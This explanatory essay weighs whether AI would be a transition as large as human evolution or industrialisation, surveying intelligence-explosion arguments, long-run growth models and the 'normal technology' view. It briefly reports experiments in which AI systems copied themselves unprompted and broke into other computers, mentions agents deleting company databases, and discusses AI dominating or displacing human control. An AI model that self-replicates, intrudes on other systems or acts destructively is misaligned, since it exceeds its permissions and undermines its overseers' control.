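Whether AI belongs on the list depends on the test, and on the information test it has a reasonable claim. *The Agentification of Scientific Research* (2026) ranks AI third, after life and language, among the great transformations of information processing, though this ranking is one physicist's judgment rather than a measurement. Writing, printing and the internet improved the storage and movement of information, but people still had to interpret it. Large language models have begun to do some of that work, which is a good reason to distinguish AI from printing.

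AI does not yet pass the individuality test. Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, raise the possibility that people and AI could become so dependent on each other that they form a single evolutionary unit. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists the early signs they point to, such as the influence of AI on people's choice of partners and careers. In a follow-up, Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, describes three ways it might happen:

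- AI systems that don't reproduce could change which people thrive, as a shared environment does.
- AI systems could reproduce and evolve by themselves, and then enter partnerships with people.
- Parents could pass AI systems on to their children, so that each human–AI pair had descendants resembling it.

Today's systems broadly fit the first description, in which human and machine never reproduce as a pair. Rainey calls the analysis speculative. *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi, 2026) adds that a new evolutionary individual need not be a new mind. It also finds that nobody has yet established the deepest form of integration between human and machine thinking.

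Szathmáry, Viktor Müller and Luc Steels argued in 2026 that AI systems able to copy themselves with variations could start to evolve. Their abstract, which the Living Library reprints, describes a possible "Life 2.0". Szathmáry told his institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, that a new major transition might follow in which such systems "replace or at least dominate humans".

The philosopher Maarten Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution of this kind would be dangerous, but thought Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had overstated how close it is. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and in some cases broke into other computers to do it. They accept that this copying did not result from evolution. They also appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no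 excuse for delaying protection against serious harm. The principle may justify precautions now, but it doesn't make a new transition more likely.

### What machines would add

The comparison with human evolution could understate the effect of superintelligence, because machines would have advantages that early humans lacked. Bostrom focuses mostly on speed, copying and invention.

He writes that an artificial neuron can operate a million times faster than a biological one. A whole mind running that much faster would do a year's thinking in about 32 seconds. But fast components do not guarantee a fast mind, and even a fast mind would have to wait for a crop to grow or a clinical trial to finish.

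The ability to copy AI systems might matter more. It takes more than 20 years to raise and train a human scientist, but a copy of an AI system would begin with everything the original knew. Its owners could turn one successful system into a million workers as quickly as they could find computers to run them, whereas a useful genetic change takes many generations to spread through a species.

Finally, a superintelligence would by definition be better than people at inventing things. Bostrom therefore calls it the last invention that humans would need to make. It could develop medicines, weapons and spacecraft. It could also develop better AI, whereas for almost all of history humans could not redesign their own brains.

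### The intelligence explosion

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes, defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

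Good's argument shows that each machine could improve on the last, but not that the improvements would stay large. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky took up this question by asking about the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much further a mind improves when it uses its improved abilities to improve itself again. He had earlier compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies away if each splitting atom causes, on average, slightly less than one more to split, but grows until something stops it if the average is slightly more than one.

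A simple example shows why one is the dividing line. Suppose an AI system starts with an ability of 100 units, and the first round of self-improvement adds 10. Each later gain is a fixed multiple, r, of the gain before it. After n rounds:

Ability = 100 + 10 × (1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹)

| Value of r | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds | After 50 rounds | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 120 | 120 | 120 | Levels off at 120 |
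| 0.9 | 165 | 188 | 199 | Levels off at 200 |
| 1 | 200 | 300 | 600 | Grows steadily |
| 1.1 | 259 | 673 | 11,739 | Grows ever faster |

When r is below one, the total approaches a limit of 100 + 10 ÷ (1 − r), however many rounds there are. A small difference in r can therefore have large effects that are hard to foresee from the early rounds. After 10 rounds, a system with r at 1.1 is only about 60 per cent ahead of one with r at 0.9, but after 50 rounds its level is nearly 60 times as high.

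The length of each round also matters. If every round took a year, even an r of 1.1 would mean long-run growth of roughly 10 per cent a year, which is hardly an explosion. But if the first round took a year and each later round took nine-tenths as long as the one before, any number of rounds would fit within ten years. If r were below one, shorter rounds would only make the process reach its limit sooner.

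Yudkowsky's evidence for high returns comes partly from human evolution. Natural selection kept producing more capable brains over millions of years, apparently without the process becoming drastically harder. But those brains were not redesigning themselves, so this is only indirect evidence about self-redesign. Experience with current AI gives his view less support. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* describes heavy investment in systems that refine their own methods, and finds that most loops of autonomous self-improvement quickly stop producing gains. These loops behave as if r were below one. In some of them, however, a fixed model only revises its own answers, which is far less than automating all the research behind a new model.

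### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. But he doubts that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate for long enough to put them orders of magnitude beyond us. Early acceleration is weak evidence that growth will keep accelerating. A famous 1960 model projected that the world's population would become infinite in 2026 because its growth had been accelerating, but that growth later slowed.

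The same thing could happen in the example above. Suppose r starts at 1.5 and drops by 0.1 after every round. The gains rise from 10 to 36 over the first six rounds, and an observer might well think an explosion had begun. The gains then shrink, and the system's ability levels off at about 374.

Thorstad's main reason to expect this is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than 40 drugs approved in the United States. By the 2000s it yielded fewer than one. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years (Moore's law), but the research needed for each doubling rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad says that machines would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems rather than the people working on them.

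A defender can accept all of this and still expect an explosion. Even if ideas become harder to find, progress can accelerate if research effort grows faster than the difficulty does. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and each doubling of their ability doubles the amount they do in a year. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, it takes three-quarters as long and progress accelerates, but if it needs three times as much, it takes one and a half times as long and progress slows. Thorstad notes that some models defenders use already include diminishing returns.

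Thorstad's own chip example looks fairly mild in these terms. An eighteenfold increase in research over 43 years, with a doubling every two years, means only about 15 per cent more research for each doubling. If machines had been doing the research, each doubling would have needed to increase their useful output by only that much to keep up the pace. But Thorstad also gives reasons to think the trend can't continue. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and a new factory costs billions of dollars.

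He also expects bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process became instantaneous and the rest did not change, the whole process would run only ten times faster. AI research includes slow physical work, such as mining materials, building factories and generating electricity. This is a strong objection to an explosion within days or weeks, but a weaker one to a watershed, because research that ran ten times faster would still fit a century of progress into a decade.

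Another question is what "more intelligent" means. The number of transistors in the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent, which few people would accept. Thorstad cites work on chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting in which computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly.

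But whether progress looks linear or exponential can depend on the scale used to measure it. In chess's Elo rating system, every extra 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so a program that gains 400 points each decade makes linear progress in its rating and exponential progress in its odds. Either side could therefore cite the same record. This should worry defenders more than critics, because a claim that machines will be a thousand times more intelligent needs a unit, and nobody has agreed on one.

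Thorstad also finds gaps in defenders' arguments. The philosopher David Chalmers proposed that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, citing how much more Turing achieved than an average person. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries had not yet been made. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with a talent for design, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent but designed nothing of the kind.

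Bostrom's more detailed argument uses an equation:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If effort rises in step with intelligence and recalcitrance stays the same, growth is exponential. To get faster growth, Bostrom supposes that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, citing past hardware and software progress that he says took roughly constant effort. Thorstad answers that the effort behind Moore's law was far from constant. He is clearly right about this, and without the assumption that recalcitrance falls, Bostrom's calculation no longer gives an explosion.

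These criticisms weaken the case for an intelligence explosion more than they weaken the original four-step argument. Thorstad criticizes predictions such as Chalmers's, in which machines surpass the cleverest human by as much as that human surpasses a mouse. The third premise requires only a gap like the one between humans and other apes, and machines might reach it slowly. Bostrom wrote in 2009 that the transition would be pivotal whether it was abrupt or gradual.

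Thorstad points out that a slower transition would give competitors time to catch up and everyone else time to learn and respond, which makes it harder for one system to take control. People would then have a better chance of continuing to direct events, even if the change in capacity were just as large in the end.

### What one past case can support

Even if every premise is true, the conclusion rests on a single precedent, because a species with human-level intelligence has come to dominate Earth only once.

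One case can settle little, as Laplace's rule of succession shows. This standard formula estimates the chance of another success as (successes + 1) ÷ (trials + 2). If the emergence of humans is the only trial, the estimate is two-thirds. But elephants, dolphins, crows and chimpanzees are also intelligent by animal standards, and none of them dominates the Earth. Counting these four as failures lowers the estimate to two-sevenths. The estimate depends mainly on what counts as a trial, so neither number is very reliable.

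The two events also differ in ways that could make superintelligence matter less or more than human intelligence did. Early humans faced animals that could not understand them, organise against them or use their inventions, whereas AI systems would face billions of people with governments, weapons and AI systems of their own. But early humans had to invent farming and writing for themselves, while an AI system can start with the whole written record.

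The emergence of human intelligence shows that a change in cognitive ability can transform a planet, even when the creatures involved are physically unimpressive. But estimates of how likely machines are to do the same, and when, have to come from evidence about AI itself.

### As large an effect, for better or worse

The comparison with human evolution concerns the size of the effect. The emergence of human intelligence was good for some and terrible for others. Humans now live longer and are far more numerous than their ancestors were, but most wild mammals are worse off. Farm animals have multiplied, which anyone who thinks their lives contain more suffering than happiness will count as a further loss.

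Bostrom thinks superintelligence could bring enormous benefit or existential disaster, and that the result may depend on the conditions people create at the start, especially the goals they give the first systems. Hochberg says that a merger between humans and AI would not necessarily be threatening, since many of life's great transitions involved a loss of independence and produced more complex and stable forms of life. But Rainey points out that when two microbes combined to form the complex cell, one became the nucleus that controls it and the other became the mitochondrion that supplies its energy. Rainey warns that humans could likewise end up in an essential but subordinate role, and that having created AI would not protect them.

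It follows that someone could accept the whole argument and still not know whether to speed AI up or slow it down.

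## The view that advanced AI would be the next jump in economic growth

People who compare AI with farming and industry usually begin with the record of economic growth. Growth was extremely slow when people lived by foraging, faster after they took up farming and much faster after they industrialised. Bostrom compares how long humans have needed, at different times, to add enough productive capacity to keep another million people alive at subsistence level. They needed about a million years a few hundred thousand years ago, two centuries by 5000 BC, and only ninety minutes in the modern world economy.

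If growth has sped up this much before, AI might speed it up again. It might do so even without being far cleverer than people, as long as it could do most human work cheaply. Supporters of this view disagree about whether past growth sped up in a few separate jumps or in a single long acceleration.

### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) describes history as a series of jumps between growth modes, periods when the world economy doubles at a roughly steady rate. He compiled 54 estimates of world output over the past two million years, most of them derived from population, and found that three modes fit them closely.

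| Growth mode | Doubling time | When it began to dominate | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | About 2 million BC | – |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC | 246-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | About AD 2020 | 144-fold |

The date for industry looks odd because Hanson counts a mode as dominant only when it contributes more than the older ones. He finds a sharp switch from hunting to farming because they competed for the same land, but the transition from farming to industry was gradual because they helped each other. When he wrote, the world economy as a whole was still doubling only about every 15 years.

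If a fourth mode brought a similar speed-up, the economy's doubling time would fall from industry's 6.3 years (about 2,300 days) to roughly 9 days with a 246-fold speed-up, or roughly 16 days with a 144-fold one. An economy that doubled every 16 days would grow several million times larger in a year.

To test his method, Hanson fitted his model only to data up to 1900. This gave almost the same doubling time for industry, 6.4 years, but put the switch to industry 40 years later. It also predicted that output would grow 22-fold over the twentieth century, when it actually grew 37-fold. He concludes that the method estimates growth rates better than dates. His dates for the next jump range from 1976 to 2120, depending on what he assumes the modes have in common.

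Hanson suggests that a faster growth mode may become possible only when the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. Computers that replace most human labour might start the next mode. He admits it is hard to see how an economy could double in two weeks, and in a later version of the paper he claims only that the pattern "weakly suggests" such a jump.

Two past speed-ups in growth can't show that a third is coming, let alone how large it would be. Hanson adds an earlier speed-up by treating the growth of animal brains as a growth mode, but bigger brains are not the same as more economic output. Bostrom repeats Hanson's figures in *Superintelligence* but says he does not place much weight on the pattern, and he thinks there are stronger reasons to take superintelligence seriously.

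### A single long acceleration

Other researchers think growth has sped up continuously. In the simplest model, the amount an economy grows each year depends on its size, y:

Growth in y per year = a × y^(1+b)

Dividing by y gives the growth rate, a × y^b. This rate is constant if b is zero and rises with the size of the economy if b is above zero. With b at 0.5, for example, an economy four times as large grows at twice the rate.

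In this model, output becomes infinite on a definite date. One divided by the growth rate falls by b every year, and growth becomes infinite when that number reaches zero. The number of years left is therefore 1 ÷ (b × current growth rate). If growth is 3 per cent and b is 0.5, for example, the number starts at 1 ÷ 0.03, or about 33, and reaches zero after about 67 years.

| Years from now | Growth rate per year | Size of the economy | Size if growth had stayed at 3 per cent |
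|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1 | 1 |
| 30 | 5.5% | 3.3 | About 2 |
| 50 | 12% | 16 | About 4 |
| 60 | 30% | 100 | About 6 |
| 65 | 120% | 1,600 | About 7 |

No real economy can become infinite, so this kind of model can describe only a limited period of history. It assumes that new output instantly becomes new capacity, but factories take years to build and ideas take years to spread. These delays make little difference when the economy grows by 3 per cent a year, but they become very important when the equation requires it to double in a week. The Earth's finite energy and materials would also eventually stop growth. The model could therefore correctly predict that growth will rise without showing where the rise would end.

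An equation of this form produced the 1960 forecast, cited by Thorstad, that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026.

### More people, more ideas

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) gives a reason why a larger economy should grow faster. Any number of people can use the same idea. If someone invents a better plough, every farmer can copy it. A larger population should come up with more inventions, and everyone can benefit from each of them. Kremer also assumes that for most of history technology limited population, so better farming led to more people rather than richer ones. The extra people then had more ideas. The model predicts that a population's growth rate will be proportional to its size, and Kremer finds that over most of history it was.

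Population and technology might have risen together for some other reason, so he also compared regions that had no contact with each other. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas cut off the Americas and Australia from the Old World, and Tasmania from Australia. The regions that started with more people later had faster technological change and population growth.

This is probably as close to an experiment as we can get from history, but it covers only a handful of regions. Larger landmasses had more people, but they also had more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, which could have produced the same ranking.

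David Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, extended the idea from population to total world output. He used estimates from 10,000 BC to 2019 and allowed for chance, since an epidemic or a change in climate might have delayed the invention of the wheel by a thousand years. His preferred estimate of b is 0.55, and the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047. When he included guesses about output going back a million years, the median date was 2060 using yearly figures after 1950, or 2041 using figures for every tenth year.

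Roodman calls his model an "outside view", meaning a forecast from the broad historical record. He contrasts it with the usual "inside view" that growth will settle at 2.5 per cent a year or less as population growth slows and poorer countries catch up. He does not expect output to become infinite, but he concludes that the world economy is less stable than the past two centuries suggest. Growth might accelerate sharply, most plausibly because of AI, but it might also collapse. In one of his simulations, output takes off and then crashes to zero because the growing economy destroys the natural resources it needs.

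The model fits recent history poorly. Industrialisation was faster than it predicts, and growth since 1960 has been slower. If b is 0.55 and output becomes infinite in 2047, 28 years after 2019, the formula above gives a rough growth rate for 2019 of 1 ÷ (0.55 × 28), or about 6.5 per cent a year. The economy was growing at roughly half that rate. Using 3 per cent in the formula instead would move the date from 2047 to about 2080.

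### How much can ancient data show?

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel found very little evidence for a long acceleration in economic growth. As far as he can tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Garfinkel also looked at archaeological data that economists had not previously used, and the most reliable datasets were a slightly poor fit for the theory. Growth clearly rose in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but he thinks a one-off change explains this at least as well as a trend thousands of years old.

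An error in one population estimate can make an acceleration appear or disappear. One common set of estimates puts world population at 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500. On these figures, population doubled about every 1,850 years before the year 1 and every 1,130 years after it, which looks like an acceleration. But if the true figure for the year 1 was 50% higher, the doubling times become about 1,670 and 2,030 years, which would mean that growth slowed.

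A commenter on the post agrees that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are too unreliable to use, but points out that growth still accelerated over longer periods and kept accelerating after 1500, when the data are better. A theory with three separate growth modes also has more adjustable parameters than a smooth curve, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. Another commenter finds sudden changes easier to believe because there are concrete stories about what caused them, while the stories about continuous growth seem vague.

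Roodman replies to Garfinkel that b does not have to equal one, as it does in Kremer's model. Any value above zero makes growth accelerate. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky, who had used the pattern in his own writing on AI, calls the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit.

Garfinkel's criticism also weakens Hanson's case, since Hanson relies on many of the same population figures. Bad data leave the ancient pattern of growth unknown and cannot show that it was steady. The forecast therefore depends much more on whether there is a good explanation for why growth sped up and for what has happened since.

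### Why growth stopped accelerating

Kremer's loop depends on people turning extra output into extra children, which they no longer do. According to Roodman, the average number of births per woman worldwide fell from about five in the early 1950s to about two and a half in the late 2010s, while the world grew much richer. Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) uses this fall in fertility to explain both the long acceleration and the steadier growth of the past 150 years. Higher output still leads to more tools and technology, but it no longer leads to many more workers, as it did for most of history.

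The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't explain why growth has been so steady. Roodman points out that standard growth models produce steady growth largely by assuming it. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that steady population growth might be the underlying cause. Yet population growth in the United States fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s, while income per person grew by a steady 1.7 per cent a year throughout.

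Newer evidence suggests that even steady percentage growth may be too optimistic. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds strong evidence that total factor productivity (how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital) grows by similar amounts rather than similar percentages. If productivity starts at 100 and rises by 2 points a year, growth is 2 per cent at first but only 1 per cent after 50 years, when productivity has reached 200.

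This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks acceleration is built into the economy, but less so for someone who expects AI to change the process, because these economies relied on human researchers and workers.

### What changes if machines replace workers

Davidson defines explosive growth as growth in world output of more than 30 per cent a year, about ten times the recent rate. At 30 per cent, the economy would double in about two and a half years instead of 23. Ajeya Cotra, his colleague at Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI using a similar growth rate, 20 to 30 per cent a year, which makes her definition easier to measure than Karnofsky's.

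The case for explosive growth is that AI could once again allow more output to lead to more workers. A factory owner today can buy more machines, but beyond some point they stand idle because nobody is free to run them. If AI systems and robots could do the work, the owner could buy more of them to run the extra machines.

Suppose $100 of machines produces $50 of goods a year without human labour. Repairs use up $10, and the owners spend another $30 on new machines. The stock of machines and its output then both grow by 30 per cent a year, without any new inventions. These figures are generous, and a real economy would need robots that can build other robots cheaply. But AI systems could also do research, and better technology would increase what each machine produces. The growth rate would then rise, much as it did in Kremer's model, with machines taking the place of the extra people. This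 could happen even if ideas kept getting harder to find, because in Roodman's model labour, machines and technology all increase together.

### Tasks that stay slow

The main objection is that some tasks will stay slow. Two centuries of mechanisation have transformed farms and factories, but income per person in the United States has not grown faster as a result. When machines make one thing cheap, people spend a larger share of their money on things that are still expensive, so further progress in the cheap sector adds less to total output. Food, for instance, is now such a small part of rich economies that doubling farm productivity again would hardly affect their growth.

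Thorstad's point about bottlenecks in AI research also applies to the whole economy. If machines took over 90 per cent of the work behind every product and all the workers moved to the remaining 10 per cent, output could rise only tenfold, and growth of 30 per cent a year would reach that limit in about nine years. If machines took over 99 per cent of the work, the same growth could last about 18 years.

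A bottleneck like this limits how long explosive growth can last but doesn't prevent it from starting. The speed of automation matters more. If machines took 50 years to take over nine-tenths of the work, the same tenfold rise would mean growth of less than 5 per cent a year, very fast by modern standards but far from explosive.

Defenders answer that earlier machines always left some tasks for people, while sufficiently advanced AI might leave almost none. This is a good reply if AI can do everything, including physical work, but a much weaker one if people keep even a few essential tasks because robots are clumsy, the law requires a human or customers prefer one. The dispute is therefore mostly about how complete automation will be and how quickly it will happen, and growth figures from 10,000 BC cannot settle either question.

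### A century of progress in a decade

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse focus on research rather than output. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they argue that AI will probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Their reasoning is roughly as follows:

1. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year.
2. On the trends of early 2025, AI research effort grows about 25-fold a year. Companies have 2.5 times as much computing power for running AI systems each year, and more efficient systems get about ten times as much work out of it.
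3. AI will probably match all human research effort within two decades, and total research effort will then grow much faster than before.
4. Research gets harder as people make the easier discoveries, and researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. Allowing for both effects, a century of progress in a decade needs research effort to rise about 600-fold over those ten years.
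5. Even if AI research effort grows only fivefold a year after matching humans, it will rise almost ten-million-fold in a decade.

The fivefold rate comes from their conservative scenario, which assumes that companies can no longer scale up the computing power used to train AI systems and that AI does not set off an intelligence explosion by improving its own software. They put the chance of such an explosion at about 50%.

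MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that experiments, equipment and physical work would slow progress, so they raise the required increase in research effort from roughly 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. Research effort could reach that level by growing about 2.5-fold a year. The conservative scenario exceeds this requirement by a factor of about a thousand.

Raising the requirement tenfold leaves a large margin, but it may be the wrong kind of allowance because it assumes that more thinking can make up for slow experiments. Sometimes it can, and the paper gives sensible examples, such as designing better experiments, reusing old data and replacing some tests with simulations. But if a drug trial has to follow patients for five years, adding researchers won't shorten it.

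MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that overall progress is an average, so mathematics, computer science and other fields that need few experiments could advance far enough to give the world a century of progress even if medicine stood still. But a high average might matter little to people waiting for a particular advance, such as a cure for dementia.

The third step is also less certain than the arithmetic around it. The 25-fold figure measures how many more AI systems of a given ability companies can run, but running more copies doesn't help with tasks the system can't do, such as choosing a good research question. The growth figures matter only once AI can do nearly everything that researchers do. The estimate then becomes much more convincing, because even a fairly small part of the expected growth would be enough.

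A century's worth of inventions would not immediately bring a century's worth of economic growth, because someone would still have to build the factories. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect robots to do this eventually, and to become cheaper as production increases, as solar panels have. The price of solar power per watt has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976, while total capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold, so the price has fallen by about 27 per cent with each doubling of capacity. People would have to help build the first advanced robots, so this kind of growth would probably start gradually.

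### Who directs a faster economy?

MacAskill and Moorhouse also imagine the events of the past century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to respond to Khrushchev's ultimatum. In another version, technology advances at its actual pace but people are awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. Either way, people have less time for each decision, which would give governments and companies a strong reason to let AI systems decide for them.

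Growth figures would not show such a handover. They show the last one poorly too, since the arrival of humans begins the slowest growth mode in Hanson's data. Roodman suggests that if AI systems do the economic modelling a century from now, they may count the welfare of artificial minds as part of world output.

An economy in which people own the machines and can shut them down could double in size on the same dates as one in which companies run by AI systems mostly trade with each other, but only the second would pass the direction test.

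## The view that AI will change the world at the pace of earlier technologies

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to take decades to change the economy and people to stay in charge of it throughout. They first set out this view in the April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which they are now turning into a book.

The word "normal" misled many readers, and Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) tried to clear up the confusion in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. Narayanan told the writer Yascha Mounk that "normal" doesn't mean mundane, and that AI may transform life as much as electricity or the industrial revolutions did. He and Kapoor call AI normal because they expect it to spread through the same slow process as those technologies. They can therefore accept that AI will pass the capacity test, but they deny that this will happen suddenly or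 that AI systems have to end up directing events.

### Four stages at different speeds

Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine-learning researchers in Seoul, divides the process into four stages:

1. Researchers improve the methods, and AI models become more capable.
2. Companies build products that make those capabilities usable. For example, language models became much more useful to programmers once companies had built coding agents, which can write, run and correct software.
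3. Early users try the products and find out what works.
4. Organisations, jobs and laws change to take full advantage of the technology.

The first stage is moving very fast. Narayanan expects the fourth to take decades. He thinks it has not really started even in software, where people adopted AI unusually early.

His main example is the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine, and gears and belts carried its power around the building. Owners first tried replacing the engine with electric power and leaving everything else alone, which didn't work. The benefits came when they realised they could send electricity wherever they needed it, and rearranged the whole factory around the assembly line. This took 40 years and required new labour laws and new ways of training and hiring workers.

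If AI follows the same path, small effects in the first ten years would be little guide to how large its effects will eventually be. But unlike electricity, AI can help an owner redesign the factory by drafting the new layout, the training manual and the contracts. Workers, customers and regulators would still have to accept them, so AI might shorten the fourth stage without removing it.

### What slows adoption

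Narayanan says that unreliability is the reason people cite most often for using AI less than they could. Tests of AI agents usually report accuracy, which can hide unreliability. Suppose two agents each succeed on 70 per cent of tasks. The first always succeeds on the same 70 tasks out of 100, so a company can safely give it those. The second has a 70 per cent chance of succeeding on any task. If each agent did all 100 tasks five times, the first would get 70 tasks right all five times, and the second about 17.

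Narayanan's team measured how consistent agents are, how well they handle small changes in their surroundings, whether they can detect their own failures, and whether people can repair the resulting damage. The team compared models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically in that time, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Narayanan thinks a company can't yet have an agent that is general-purpose, works without supervision and is safe to use where mistakes have serious consequences, so it has to give up one of the three.

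Law also slows adoption. Medical regulators require clinical trials, which can take 10 to 15 years, and some rules forbid productive uses of today's AI systems. Narayanan accepts that many of these rules exist for good reasons.

Software has few such rules, which makes it a useful test. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, divide the work of software engineers into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering a product they have tested and take responsibility for. AI has greatly sped up the coding, but Narayanan estimates that coding was only about a third of the work. If AI made coding instant and changed nothing else, a team would finish in two-thirds of the time and could produce 50 per cent more.

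How much faster coding would raise developers' output depends heavily on the share of their time they spend coding. Studies that Narayanan and Kapoor cite found shares from 9 to 61 per cent. If coding became instant, output would rise by about 10 per cent at the low end and 156 per cent at the high end.

They don't expect better models to remove the rest of the work. Once anyone can hand a decision to AI, doing so no longer gives a company an advantage, so people move on to harder decisions. This argument holds only as long as people remain better than AI at those harder decisions. Somebody also has to be accountable for the product, and Narayanan and Kapoor want norms, laws and policies to ensure that a human is. Such rules could well last, but a government that feared falling behind could repeal them.

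### Control rather than raw intelligence

The argument from human evolution depends on machines far surpassing people. Narayanan thinks this idea misunderstands human ability, because in most tasks people are limited by their learning and tools rather than their biology. Someone from the ancient past would find us superintelligent, although our brains are no better than theirs. In his view, AI is another tool, so better AI also makes the people who use it more capable. The important contest is then between people using AI and AI systems acting alone.

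He adds that some tasks have limits that no intelligence can overcome. Nobody will ever predict the exact weather a year ahead, because tiny errors in a chaotic system grow too fast. He believes a surprising number of tasks are like this and that people are already close to the limit on them. The weather example is convincing, but it doesn't show how common such tasks are.

People equipped with AI will outperform AI alone only if they add something, such as noticing errors that the system misses. Checking also takes time, which puts a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors don't check. Some people consider human control too expensive to last. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that cases of badly supervised agents deleting company databases make the news because they are unusual, but they admit that nobody has good data on how often people leave AI unsupervised in risky work.

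In their picture, the worker of the future resembles a crane operator, who decides where the load goes while the machine does the heavy lifting. Narayanan thinks a world in which AI systems owned companies and hired and fired people would be a disaster for dignity and democracy even if those systems had good goals, and he wants governments to prevent it. He says that human control is not guaranteed but is the future he wants to work towards. His claim about control is therefore partly a recommendation, and the evidence that technologies spread slowly does little to support it, because people could also hand over decisions slowly.

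Narayanan thinks his framework is correct "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He doesn't expect even this to put everyone out of work at once. A company might announce that its AI had built a successor when the system had only tried thousands of small adjustments and kept the best. Replacing the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people who improve AI worldwide would be a much greater achievement. AI does best on tasks whose results it can easily check, and nobody has a clear test for creativity.

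### Acemoglu's estimate

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made a well-known estimate of how little might change in the first ten years. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he calculated that AI would raise total factor productivity in the United States by no more than 0.66 per cent over a decade, or less than 0.07 per cent a year. His method is simple:

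Gain in productivity = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

He assumed that AI could affect about 20 per cent of work tasks, and that within ten years employers would find it worth using for about 23 per cent of those, or 4.6 per cent of all tasks. Early experiments suggested that AI would cut the labour cost of a task by about 27 per cent on average, which would lower its total cost by about 14.4 per cent. Multiplying 4.6 per cent by 14.4 per cent gives 0.66 per cent. He then lowered the figure to less than 0.53 per cent, because the experiments had mostly tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn.

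The assumptions are based on the AI of 2023 and early 2024, before companies widely used coding agents. More generous assumptions give a much larger result. If AI affected half of all tasks and saved 30 per cent of their cost, productivity would rise by 15 per cent in ten years, or about 1.4 per cent a year. This would be a major boom, but far below the 30 per cent annual growth that Davidson calls explosive.

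The method leaves out entirely new products and faster scientific progress, the effects that people who expect a watershed care about most. Acemoglu chose to stop at ten years, and he doubted that anyone could forecast AI's effect on research much further ahead. His estimate is therefore compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI will matter as much as industrialisation. A technology that takes 40 years to reshape factories might easily add less than 1 per cent to productivity in its first ten years.

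### A dispute about history

Narayanan and Kapoor make a judgment about history as well as about AI when they choose electricity as their model. Fisher and Severini, who study politics at Georgetown University, argue in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) that most of the dispute is about such judgments. They call people who expect AI to remake society "transformationalists" and their opponents "skeptics". Strong transformationalists think the change is inevitable, while weak ones think it is likely. Weak skeptics make long-run forecasts of their own but expect progress to level off. Strong skeptics doubt that such forecasts are worth making.

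Fisher and Severini find three questions that everyone in the debate has to answer, if only by assumption:

1. Is non-biological intelligence possible, and would we know if we had achieved it? Some philosophers think that only biological evolution can produce intelligence.
2. What is the right time frame for a prediction? Acemoglu looks ten years ahead. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who predicts a merger of human and machine intelligence in the 2040s, starts his trend line at the Big Bang.
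3. What path does technology follow? Progress stagnates if bottlenecks multiply faster than the innovations that break them, stays steady if the two keep pace, and accelerates if innovations get ahead.

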